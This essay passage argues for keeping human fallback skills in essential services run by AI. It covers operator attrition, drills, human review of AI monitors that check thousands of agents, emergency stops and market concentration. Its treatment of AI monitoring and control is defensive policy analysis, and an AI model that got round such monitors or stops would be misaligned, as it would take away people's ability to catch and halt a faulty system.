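Some skills become unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen.

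This is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but the new technique replaced the old one partly because it could cope with its own failures. Whether a service should preserve its old skills depends on whether the AI could fail in a way that only people could handle. If a cyberattack disables the software that runs a power grid, better software of the same kind may be no use, and people may have to run the grid themselves. There is less need to preserve the skills behind a hospital newsletter, which can be delayed if the AI tool that writes it breaks down.

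In a Guardian article summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that doctors who have forgotten how to reason through a case might recover the ability, but those who never learned might not. They propose that trainees regularly work through cases without AI. American aviation regulators give pilots similar advice about switching off the autopilot.

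### How a service loses its manual fallback

A service can lose the ability to fall back on manual operation because people leave, even if nobody forgets how to do the work. Suppose a water supply has 100 operators qualified to run it by hand and needs at least 60 to do so. AI now does the work, so the company trains nobody new, and 15 percent of the remaining operators leave each year.

| End of year | Calculation | Qualified operators |
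|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 0.85 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 × 0.85² | 72 |
| 3 | 100 × 0.85³ | 61 |
| 4 | 100 × 0.85⁴ | 52 |

The company loses its fallback in the fourth year, with no visible effect. The water keeps flowing, and costs are probably lower than ever.

If the remaining operators have lost skill and become 10 percent less effective, the 61 left after three years can do the work of only 55, so the company loses its fallback a year earlier than it would through staff losses alone.

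Suppose operators take two years to train. If a manager waits until the end of the third year, when numbers are just above the minimum, no new operators will be ready until the end of the fifth. By then only 44 of the original staff will be left. To have new operators ready by the end of the fourth year, the company must start training them at the end of the second, when it still has 12 more than it needs. This is a small-scale example of the Collingridge dilemma, because the training looks most wasteful while there is still time for it to work.

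Keeping 60 operators indefinitely means training 9 new ones a year to replace the 15 percent lost annually. The company also needs somebody qualified to teach them, manual controls that still work, and instructions that match the current equipment. It should check that the next city isn't planning to call the same people in an emergency.

The only convincing test is to run part of the service by hand and measure the results. An unannounced drill at a busy time shows more than one on a quiet Sunday with two weeks' notice, but it is more likely to hurt someone. A reasonable compromise is to start with simulations, then run one district at a time by hand with the AI ready to take over.

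Practising without AI can harm the people a service is meant to help. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5 percent of examinations, compared with 31.9 percent before. If they worked without it one day in ten, their overall rate would fall by slightly less than one percentage point. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so practising without it should do their patients little harm. A hospital could reduce the harm further by having the doctor search unaided first and then switch the AI on for a second look, though each appointment would take longer.

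### AI that watches AI

Agent-centred monitoring can increase the dependence on AI that systemic measures try to limit. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes. If each agent took 100 actions an hour, together they would take a million. A person checking one action every ten seconds could check 360 an hour, so checking them all would require almost 2,800 people working at once. If AI monitors referred only one action in 1,000 to a human, three people would be enough.

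No company will hire 2,800 people to monitor its agents, so the choice is between AI monitors and far fewer agents. eWeek describes OpenAI's monitoring as largely automated: some programs examine a model's internal activity and others investigate the findings. Automated monitoring is far better than none, but the three remaining people see only what the monitors send them and may gradually lose the ability to recognise a problem that the monitors miss.

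A company can limit the dependence by stopping its agents whenever the monitors fail, as OpenAI does when its central stop system fails. People could also read a random sample of the actions that the monitors passed, which would keep them in practice and reveal some of the monitors' mistakes.

### Stopping a system that people rely on

The rule of stopping when in doubt suits a research company, where a false alarm wastes some time and computing power. In a hospital or a power grid, shutting down over a false alarm could kill people, so staff will hesitate to use the emergency stop and managers will be tempted to make it harder to use, which leaves very little control.

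Keeping staff ready to take over from AI systems resolves most of this conflict. If doctors and engineers can do so within minutes, the people in charge can reasonably stop a system on weak evidence of misalignment. Otherwise, they will want to be nearly certain first. Agent-centred safeguards in essential services therefore depend on this systemic one, which safety plans written only by AI developers could easily overlook.

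### How many developers should there be?

Agent-centred oversight is easier with only a few developers. A regulator that wanted ten evaluators inside each company would need 30 people for three companies and 300 for 30. Limits would also be easier to negotiate among three companies. But if those three had equal shares of the market, the failure of one would leave a third of users looking for a replacement, compared with about one in 30 if there were 30 equal companies.

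In the systemic account, having more developers makes each one easier to leave, but they may also compete harder and delegate more to AI than any of them would like. A government could try to reduce lock-in without adding competitors by strictly overseeing the few companies that train the most capable models and requiring them to make it easy for customers to switch. However, a customer with only three choices could still be in trouble if all three raised their prices.

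Models that anyone can download create a similar conflict. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it after the supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall every copy. The conflict is much milder for specialised systems, because software that only marks polyps on a video cannot take over a data centre. Essential services should probably use the narrowest system that does the job and own a copy of it.

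### When better alignment makes people less prepared

Success in alignment could weaken the systemic defences, because operators get less practice at taking over from an AI system that rarely fails. They can practise twelve times a year if the system fails monthly, but most will never get the chance if it fails once in ten years.

Suppose a system fails every month, and each failure costs $100,000 because experienced staff deal with it quickly. That is $1.2 million a year. A more reliable system fails once a decade, but nobody remembers what to do, so the failure costs $50 million, or $5 million a year on average. The more reliable system is therefore more expensive and more dangerous. If the staff had kept up their skills through drills, the same rare failure would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 a year, plus the cost of the drills.

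This means that the budget for practice should not shrink as the AI improves, not that we should want worse AI. That budget is hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong for eight years.

### Measures that help under both accounts

Some measures would be worth having whichever account is right, though none of them is free.

| Measure | If the AI misbehaves | If people have become dependent | Cost |
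|---|---|---|---|
| Tested manual fallback | People can switch it off | The service can continue without it | Salaries for work that AI could do, and somewhat worse results during practice |
| Outside evaluators who can publish what they find | The developer cannot easily hide it | They can also report missed drills and unrealistic savings targets | Fees, delays and some loss of commercial secrecy |
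| A cap on how much of a service AI may run in its first years | Less damage from one bad model | Skills and alternatives survive for longer | Slower savings, and slower benefits to users |
| A deadline for answering each serious warning | Small incidents lead to repairs | Nobody can quietly leave a problem for a successor | Staff time, and halts that prove unnecessary |
| Complete records in a format that others can read | Investigators can work out what happened | Another supplier can take over | Engineering work, storage and some risk to privacy |

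Manual fallback should come first because it makes stopping possible in both cases, but it is expensive. Suppose the water company's 100 operators earn $100,000 each, so replacing them with AI appears to save $10 million a year. Keeping 60 of them would reduce those savings by $6 million, before training and equipment costs. If the fallback would prevent $200 million of damage in a crisis, it pays for itself when the chance of a crisis is above 3 percent a year, since 0.03 × $200 million is $6 million. The company could lower the cost by giving the operators other useful work between drills.

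Nobody knows the chance of such a crisis, and a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to underestimate it. The company should at least subtract the cost of a fallback before it announces how much AI will save, because Robodebt showed how hard it is to restore a check once a budget depends on the savings from removing it. Competition makes the problem worse where a company can undercut its rivals by keeping no fallback. But most water and electricity suppliers have few foreign rivals, so a government could require all of them to keep a fallback without waiting for an international agreement.
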